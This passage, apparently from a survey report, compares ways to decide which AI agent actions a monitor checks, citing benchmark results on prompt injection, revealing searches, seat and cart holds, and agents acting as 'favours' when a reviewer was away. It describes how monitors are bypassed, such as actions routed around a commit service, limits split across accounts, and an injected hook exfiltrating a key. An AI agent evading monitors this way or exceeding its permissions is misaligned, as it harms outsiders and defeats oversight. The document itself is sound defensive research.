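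- **FavorBench**, from Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, has agents share resources while a reviewer approves changes to one another's property. When the reviewer became unavailable, the agents began making changes as favours, all within their own permissions. Favours by at least three models significantly harmed parties who weren't involved.

Simulating outsiders takes a lot of computation. In BazaarBench's main test runs, the 80 other agents made 223,203 of the 279,972 calls to language models, or about 80%. A benchmark could use simpler programs for the outsiders, as Byrd did, but their behaviour would still determine the result. For example, a hold will seem harmless if simulated shoppers always come back the next day, and much worse than it is if they never do. *BazaarBench* therefore presents its results as measurements of simulated markets, not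 estimates for real ones. Shops could help make such simulations more realistic by publishing how often customers return for an item they had found unavailable.

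## Ways to decide which actions a monitor covers

Whoever deploys an agent (its operator) has to decide which of its actions a monitor checks, usually without a benchmark that measures harm to outsiders. The operator could check actions at the moment of commitment, label each tool in advance, limit the effects an action may have, control everything that leaves the agent's computer, or cap running totals. The operator can combine these rules, but each has a drawback.

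### Checking at commitment

In *Authority at Commit Time*, Jesus Salas proposes a central service that alone can carry out agents' committed actions. An agent may work for hours from information that goes out of date, so the service tests each proposal against the situation when it arrives:

1. The agent submits the action it wants to take, its evidence, and a list of what the work depended on. The list can include company policies, facts about a customer, and the versions of the model and tools the agent used.
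2. The service looks up the current version of everything on the list. If something relevant has changed, it rejects the proposal, and the agent starts again from current information.
3. If nothing relevant has changed, a verifier checks the proposal and its evidence.
4. If the proposal passes, the service records it under a unique identifier and carries it out. An agent that loses its connection and submits the same proposal again gets the earlier decision back, and the service doesn't act twice.

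Suppose the Bergen agent chooses a €240 flight in the morning, and at noon the company lowers its limit for that route to €200. The service would reject the agent's afternoon proposal to buy the seats. A new company rule about laptops would not affect whether the service accepts the proposal.

Salas tried this in three runs of a simulated supplier-approval process in which the tax standard changed partway through. Each time, the system repeated the tax check and kept the legal check, which the change hadn't affected.

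The rule works best for payments, deployments and similar actions that are hard to undo, but it depends on agents having no other way to act. In another of Salas's tests, the service approved 18 commands and all 18 took effect. When some actions bypassed the service through a separate login, eight more took effect and were missing from the service's records. Comparing those records with the outside system's log revealed all eight within 131 milliseconds, but only after they had taken effect.

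Non-binding actions can do harm before the agent submits anything. The service would not receive the Bergen agent's searches or its twelve seat holds. Rejecting the proposal could add to the harm, because the agent would repeat its searches and perhaps hold another twelve seats while the old holds were still in effect.

Salas partly concedes this. If an agent sends protected data to an outside party through a search or a "nominally read-only tool call", nobody can undo the disclosure, so the service should check that too. The extra checks make the rule safer but much less appealing, since an agent may make hundreds of outside requests for each payment. They also don't help with holds, which the agent can release.

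### Labelling tools in advance

A label lets a monitor decide quickly whether to cover an action, without working out the action's consequences. *SPECMEM* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses labels to speed up agents without causing accidents. The system guesses an agent's next tool call from the user's past calls, before the model has finished writing it. Running the guessed call immediately saves time, but a wrong guess can do lasting damage. If a user who paid her sister last week now wants to pay a plumber, the system might pay the sister again.

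Each tool therefore has a "safe_to_speculate" flag, and the system runs a guessed call early only if the flag is true. The flag is true if the tool only reads, or if the system can hold back its effects or compensate for them. It is false if the tool has irreversible side effects.

Song and colleagues compared this with two other policies in simulated streams of 400 calls:

| When the system runs a guessed call early | Wrong irreversible actions |
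|---|---|
| Always | 124 |
| For unsafe tools, only if the request closely resembles a past one | 40 |
| Only if the flag is true | 0 |

Song and colleagues point out that the zero follows from the design, because the system never runs an unsafe tool early. The design also made about 41 correct calls in each stream wait. Similarity between requests was a poor guide because a request to pay the plumber can look almost the same as a request to pay the sister.

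The flag prevents the mistakes it was designed for. But the flag would probably be true for a cart hold, because the agent can release the hold, and for a web search, because a search only reads information.

*Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) examines what such early searches disclose. In its example, a user asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. The agent searches for tenant law, but also looks up available apartments, eviction law and loan rates in case it needs them later. It uses only the first search in its answer. The companies that received the other searches have reason to think the user is facing eviction and short of money, though the user said neither.

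The researchers wrote 30 tasks with a sensitive topic behind each. They then gave another language model the requests that outside companies would have received and asked it to pick the topic from a list:

| What the system did with early calls | Topics identified |
|---|---|
| Made none | 44% |
| Sent all of them | 97% |
| Sent only calls to read-only tools | 97% |
| Sent only calls to tools on an approved list | 97% |
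| Sent all of them and cleaned up its records afterwards | 97% |
| Reworded sensitive requests before sending them | 53% |
| Ran them on a local substitute | 42% |

The read-only restriction made no difference because all the calls that revealed information were reads. Only changing or withholding requests before they were sent helped. When a language model planned the searches for the same tasks, the observer identified 49% of the topics without protection, 4% with rewording and none with the local substitute. These rates come from tasks built around sensitive topics, so they don't estimate how much everyday searches reveal.

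Labels could cover disclosure if somebody wrote them for that purpose. The harder problem is that a tool's effect often depends on its arguments, the details the agent supplies with each call. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) therefore assigns a risk tier to each call rather than each tool. A narrow database search can be in the lowest tier, while a bulk export through the same tool can be in a much higher one. Adding a private calendar event is low-risk, but rescheduling a meeting and notifying all invitees is not. The paper also puts unsent draft emails in a low tier, which suits a private draft but not the one in the Bergen team's shared mailbox.

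*Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) uses language models to rate each tool's risk from 1 to 5 based only on its name and description. Read-only tools with no side effects get a 1. A description such as "adds an item to the cart" doesn't specify whether the shop then takes the item off sale, so the rating may not reflect that effect.

Song and colleagues also acknowledge that some tools need a separate decision for each call. Deciding per call works if the arguments contain the relevant information, as they do for a bulk export. It doesn't help when an agent renews the same hold for the tenth time, because the tool and arguments are the same as the first time.

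Labels are most useful for a small set of tools with predictable effects, such as a company's own tools for issuing refunds and looking up orders. Labels for these tools take little effort to apply, and the operator can review the whole list in an afternoon. Labels work less well for a general browser, where the same "click" action might open a photograph or reserve a hotel room.

### Bounding what an action can do

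A monitor could compare an action's actual effects with what somebody has allowed. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, express the central condition as

Eff(*S*, *a*) ⊆ Req(*a*)

*a* is an action and *S* is the state in which the agent takes it, including the agent's memory, its tools and the stage of the task. Eff(*S*, *a*) is the set of effects the action actually has in that state, and Req(*a*) is the set of effects the monitor has verified as part of the request. The condition Eff(*S*, *a*) ⊆ Req(*a*) means that every effect in the first set must also be in the second.

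The monitor then compares the request with two further limits:

Req(*a*) ⊆ *P* ⊆ *B*

*P* is what the agent may do at the moment, and *B* is a ceiling that the user fixed when granting permission. *P* can grow as the agent proves reliable, but never beyond *B*. Zhang and Zhang require this limit because an agent may produce the evidence of its own reliability, for example by passing tests it ran itself. They prove that if these conditions hold for every action, and the agent can't bypass or tamper with the monitor, then the agent never has an effect outside a ceiling set by the user.

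To apply the condition to a cart hold, *S* also has to include the shop's rules, which Zhang and Zhang don't list. Suppose a monitor takes "add to cart" at face value, so that Req(*a*) contains one effect, the item appearing in the user's cart:

| Shop's rule | What adding an item really does | Does the condition hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The cart remembers items but doesn't reserve them | Puts the item in the cart | Yes |
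| The cart reserves an item for 20 minutes | Also stops other people from buying the item | No |
| Adding an item restarts a 15-minute hold on the whole basket | Also keeps everything else in the basket off sale for longer | No |

The agent sends the same request in all three shops. In the third shop, adding a pair of socks could renew the holds on ten jackets that the request doesn't mention, so labeling each call would miss this too.

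To satisfy the condition, the monitor has to include "nobody else can buy these items for the next 15 minutes" in Req(*a*). It can then check whether *P* allows that. The monitor will block the hold if the user has permitted the agent only to compare products. But if the user has told the agent to reserve anything it chooses, the hold passes every test, because *B* reflects only what the user allows. A shop or regulator would have to supply a separate limit to protect other shoppers.

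A grant can also include a budget, which limits how many protected actions the agent may take. With a budget of ten, an agent could place ten holds but not renew them. The user could grant another ten.

Zhang and Zhang's model is particularly useful for proposals, because moving from drafting to sending can end a grant of permission even if the agent and its tools haven't changed. Zhu and Wang's separate certificates for each stage of a task work similarly.

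The main difficulty is knowing Eff(*S*, *a*). A company can list the effects of its own database commands, but it may not know how an outside shop's cart works. Agents can also combine permitted actions to cause harm, such as a leak. Zhang and Zhang show that no program can work out every such combination exactly, because an agent may write and run arbitrary code. A monitor therefore has to overestimate the possible effects, so it will block some harmless work.

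The paper's guarantee does not cover the confidentiality of information. The paper also doesn't measure how often agents exceed old permissions or how often its system would interrupt users, so the proof shows what a correct monitor would achieve but not how difficult it is to build one.

### Controlling the system boundary

An operator can inspect everything at the point where it leaves the agent's computer, rather than list the agent's tools or predict its effects. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) runs the agent in a virtual machine and routes its file changes and network requests through a monitor outside. The monitor doesn't depend on the agent to report its actions. If the agent writes its own script to contact an airline, the monitor receives a network request, just as it would if the agent used an official booking tool.

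Kairos first applies fixed rules written by the operator. It refuses any action that a rule forbids. It releases an action if the details that steer it, such as a recipient's address, come from a trusted source and the destination is allowed to receive the data. It defers all other actions to a person or a language model, which Hempel and colleagues call an oracle.

While a deferred action waits, Kairos treats it in one of three ways:

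| Action | What happens before the decision |
|---|---|
| Changing a file | Kairos applies the change to a private copy, and the agent continues with that copy |
| Sending a request that changes something elsewhere, such as submitting a form | Kairos delays the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply |
| Fetching a web page | The agent waits, because it needs the real reply |

*Staging* means keeping effects in a private copy or a queue until a monitor approves them, which gives the monitor time to collect evidence. In one example, an online guide tells the agent to install a hook, a small script that runs automatically whenever the agent saves a version of its code. Many projects use hooks, so the monitor can't tell at first whether this one is harmful, and Kairos stages it. When the agent next saves its work, the hook tries to send a private key to an attacker. Kairos blocks the request,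 and the oracle then discards the hook.

Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos mainly against prompt injection. On AgentDojo, a standard set of such attacks, it reduced the attackers' success rate from 47.0% to 2.7% with GPT-4.1 as the agent. When there was no attack, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without it. In these harmless runs, the fixed rules released 83% of actions without consulting a language model. The oracle decided the rest and wrongly refused one action.

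The oracle made the agent much more useful. When Hempel and colleagues removed it and refused every action that the fixed rules couldn't approve, the agent completed only 42.7% of its tasks, and the attack rate stayed about the same.

Oracle calls increased the number of tokens (the units of text a language model processes) by 17.7% in harmless runs and 33.6% under attack. In separate timings, the monitor added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each web request, far less than the time a model takes to write its next step.

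Staging caused problems on longer tasks with less predictable steps. Tasks that continued past one staged or delayed action succeeded at 90% of their usual rate, compared with 62% for tasks that continued past two or more. Later steps often depended on something that hadn't actually happened yet.

The attack tests also didn't use the virtual machine. The benchmarks simulate their tools inside one program, so Hempel and colleagues converted each simulated call into the kind of event Kairos would receive. The results are good evidence for the way Kairos makes decisions, but the tests don't show whether an agent could escape the virtual machine.

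A monitor must also judge correctly the actions it covers. Kairos would receive the request for each of the Bergen agent's seat holds. If the operator's rules didn't mention the airline, Kairos would defer the first request to the oracle, which would probably allow it because the director had asked for flights. The oracle also gets the history of the agent's actions, so it could reject a request by the twelfth hold, but only if its instructions included considering other travellers. Hempel and colleagues exclude attacks on availability from their threat model, and keeping seats off sale harms availability.

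Delaying a hold can also disrupt the agent's plans. While Kairos delays the request, the agent has a reply saying the hold succeeded, but the seats are still on sale. If somebody else buys them, the agent may have planned the rest of the trip around a flight it can't get. Staging a draft in a shared folder is much easier, because the agent can keep editing its private copy while colleagues use the old version.

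The boundary is also a good place to deal with revealing searches. Kairos decides whether to allow each search before sending it, and it can look for words from files the operator has marked as sensitive. With the bakery's accounts marked, it might detect "Wakefield" and defer the search for property agents. It could miss a search that conveyed the same plan in different words, and it would also stop to examine many innocent searches that shared a word with the accounts. Since the monitor already handles each request before it leaves, an operator could also have it reword searches using the method that worked for Mohammadi and colleagues.

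### Limiting running totals

Some harms depend mainly on how much an agent does. A monitor can detect these by adding up the agent's actions:

*T* = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ

Each *w* is the amount one action adds to the total *T*. For a hold, it could be the number of items times the minutes they are off sale. For a search, it could be 1, with a separate total for each recipient. For a cancelled order, it could be the number of shares. The monitor blocks the next action if it would take *T* above a limit *L*.

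Suppose a shop limits each account to 120 item-minutes of holds a day, not counting holds that end in a purchase. A shopper who holds two coats for 20 minutes and buys neither uses 40 item-minutes. An agent trying to hold ten handbags for 20 minutes each would reach the limit after six. Without the limit, it could keep all ten off sale for six hours, or 3,600 item-minutes, so the limit would prevent about 97% of that.

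The calculation changes if the user has several accounts. With *m* accounts, the most they can hold is

*m* × *L*

Thirty accounts would restore the full 3,600 item-minutes without any exceeding its limit. *AgentValve* (2026), which proposes a design for approving payments between agents, reports the same pattern in a simulated network. When one participant created *m* false identities behind a shared gateway, ordinary limits on the number or value of payments let through *m* times as much, while a limit on the gateway stayed the same however many identities there were.

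A shop can limit how long each item may be reserved without being bought, counting all accounts together. If the limit is an hour a day for each handbag, an agent can keep ten handbags off sale for a combined ten hours a day at most, however many accounts it uses. Once a handbag's hour is used up, honest shoppers can't reserve it either, but they can still buy it.

Another remedy is to identify linked accounts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying every agent to a human, so that others can tell when several agents belong to the same person. It also suggests using statistics to find linked accounts, as online marketplaces do with fake reviews. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that tying limits to verified identities makes people more accountable but adds administrative work. It also notes that coordinating limits across agents, tools and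 tasks remains an open problem.

Splitting has a different result for searches. If the bakery sends its three searches to three unrelated search engines, each operator gets only one clue, so its estimate that the factory will close rises to about 6% instead of 69%. The split protects the bakery, provided the operators don't share data, and a limit on searches per recipient would encourage it. But counting searches is a crude measure, because three searches like the bakery's can reveal more than a hundred about the weather. Mohammadi and colleagues' design includes a disclosure budget for each task, but somebody has to decide how much each request reveals. Their prototype labeled this automatically and did poorly, scoring 0.10 out of 1 for agreement with a stronger model on which arguments were sensitive.

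Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, built a system that combines running totals with rules for individual actions. In their example, an agent has permission to restart a computer service, and a planted instruction makes it do so repeatedly. Each restart is allowed, but together they keep the service offline, much as repeated holds keep a handbag off sale.

Ration sets some limits from the user's request, such as "at most three emails", and blocks anything beyond them. It sets others from past harmless runs of similar tasks. For each kind of task, it records the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something or contact an outside party, and the tokens used. Each limit is normally the 95th percentile of those runs, so about one in 20 went over it. When an agent reaches one of these limits, Ration prompts it to reconsider and then raises the limit by half, rather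 than blocking it outright.

On AgentDyn, a set of open-ended tasks with prompt injections, Du and colleagues added the controls one at a time:

| Controls in use | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| Limits on single actions from the user's request | 22.4% | 59.4% |
| Also totals from the user's request | 9.1% | 63.0% |
| Also a list of tools normal for the task | 5.9% | 63.6% |
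| Also totals from past runs | 1.4% | 57.3% |

The totals taken from the user's request helped considerably. Those from past runs stopped most of the remaining attacks but interfered somewhat with the agent's work. On a second benchmark's telecom tasks, they left the attack rate unchanged at 6.4%, and Ration used about a third more tokens than an unprotected agent. Ration needs a language model only to set the limits at the start of a task, and uses simple arithmetic after that.

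These tests measure attacks on the user, so they don't show how well Ration would protect other people. Its flexible limits could be too weak to protect them. Suppose the limit for a shopping task starts at 20 changes, and the user has told the agent to make 180 cart additions. The limit would rise to 30, 45 and so on, and Ration would prompt the agent to reconsider only six times. An agent with clear instructions to continue would probably keep going. A fixed limit would stop it, but would also stop some honest agents with unusually long tasks.

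A limit on totals also has to count the right thing. Limits on the ratio of orders to trades, for instance, can stop honest market makers before they stop a spoofer who places one large false order. Even a well-chosen limit won't prevent the first bad proposal from misleading someone, though it can prevent many more from filling a review queue.

### What wider coverage costs

Any of these rules can send more actions to a reviewer. In OpenAI's example of 10,000 actions, Auto-review inspected the 720 that left the sandbox. Inspecting all 10,000 would take about 14 times as many reviews. More reviews also mean more mistakes, and Anthropic's auto mode had a false-positive rate of 0.4%. Combining the two gives a rough idea of the cost:

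| | Review 720 actions | Review all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | About 3 | About 40 |
| Chance that a harmless task of 100 actions is interrupted | 3% | 33% |

This table combines figures from two companies' products for illustration and doesn't describe either product. The second row also assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent and that each task has the same share of reviewed actions. A reviewer would probably make fewer mistakes with routine edits inside a sandbox than with requests that leave it, so 40 may be too high. But 40 could be too low if the reviewer also had to judge whether a hold was unfair to other shoppers, which neither company designed its reviewer to do.

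Whether the extra reviews are worthwhile depends on how many of the other 9,280 actions are harmful. Suppose the reviewer catches 83% of the harmful ones, as auto mode did with overeager actions. If there is one harmful action, the operator will have to accept about 45 extra false alarms for each one caught. If there are ten, it will be between four and five. A false alarm may delay an agent by a few seconds while it finds another route, so even 45 could be acceptable if the harm were a leaked merger plan, but would be too many if it were a jacket being off sale for 15 minutes.

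An operator can reduce the number of actions a language model must review by letting fixed rules decide the easy cases. If the rules released 83% of actions, as they did in Kairos's harmless runs, the model would have to review 1,700 of the 10,000, which is still more than twice as many as 720. The proportion would be different for other work, and the remaining actions would be harder to judge.

Running totals take even less computation, because a program can add up the minutes an agent keeps goods on hold without assessing why the agent wants them. The operator could record every action and send only unusual totals to a reviewer. This would miss harm from one revealing search, but it suits harms that build up gradually.

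### Matching the rules to the harms

The table compares how the five rules would handle four kinds of harm. The entries are judgements based on how the rules work, because nobody has tested all five on the same cases.

| Rule | Holds | Cancelled orders | Revealing queries | Proposals acted on | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check at commitment | Misses them | Checks only the completed trade | Misses them unless disclosure counts as commitment | Catches sent messages but misses shared drafts | Operator |
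| Label tools in advance | Catches them if the labels cover reservations | Can send every order for review but can't pick out false ones | Misses them if "read-only" means "safe" | Catches a tool for posting but may miss a draft saved in a shared folder | Operator, perhaps with labels from the tool's maker |
| Bound effects | Catches them if the monitor knows the shop's rules and the ceiling forbids them | Can limit an order's size but not the false impression it gives | Outside Zhang and Zhang's guarantee | Catches a move from drafting to sending | Operator, with information from the receiving service |
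| Control the system boundary | Covers every request but may approve it | Covers every order, but delays would harm honest trading | Can block or reword them before they leave | Can keep a draft private until approval | Operator |
| Limit running totals | Catches repeated holds, unless the user splits them across accounts | Catches floods of orders but may stop market makers first | Limits how much one recipient learns | Protects reviewers' time but doesn't stop a single bad proposal | Operator, receiving service or regulator |

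An agent's operator can apply every rule in some form, because it controls the agent's tools and network connection. It has good reason to apply them to queries that could reveal secrets, since the secrets usually belong to the operator or its users. It has much less reason to limit holds that help its user but harm other shoppers.

The receiving service is better placed to deal with holds, because a shop knows how many handbags it has and how long each has been off sale, even if the requests come from agents with different operators. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that websites set limits for agents based on whom they represent, instead of blocking them all. Anonymous agents would get roughly the same access as anonymous human visitors, while an agent that proved whom it represented would share that person's subscription. A service can also redesign the action so that an unfinished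 request reserves nothing, as servers do with SYN cookies.

An operator and a single exchange may both lack the information to detect false orders, so a regulator has to require shared records such as the Consolidated Audit Trail. Regulators can also set limits for a whole industry, which keeps a careful shop or exchange from losing customers to one with looser rules. But regulators generally act too late to prevent a particular hold or search.

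An operator can keep draft proposals private until somebody approves them, and a recipient can limit how many proposals each account may have waiting.
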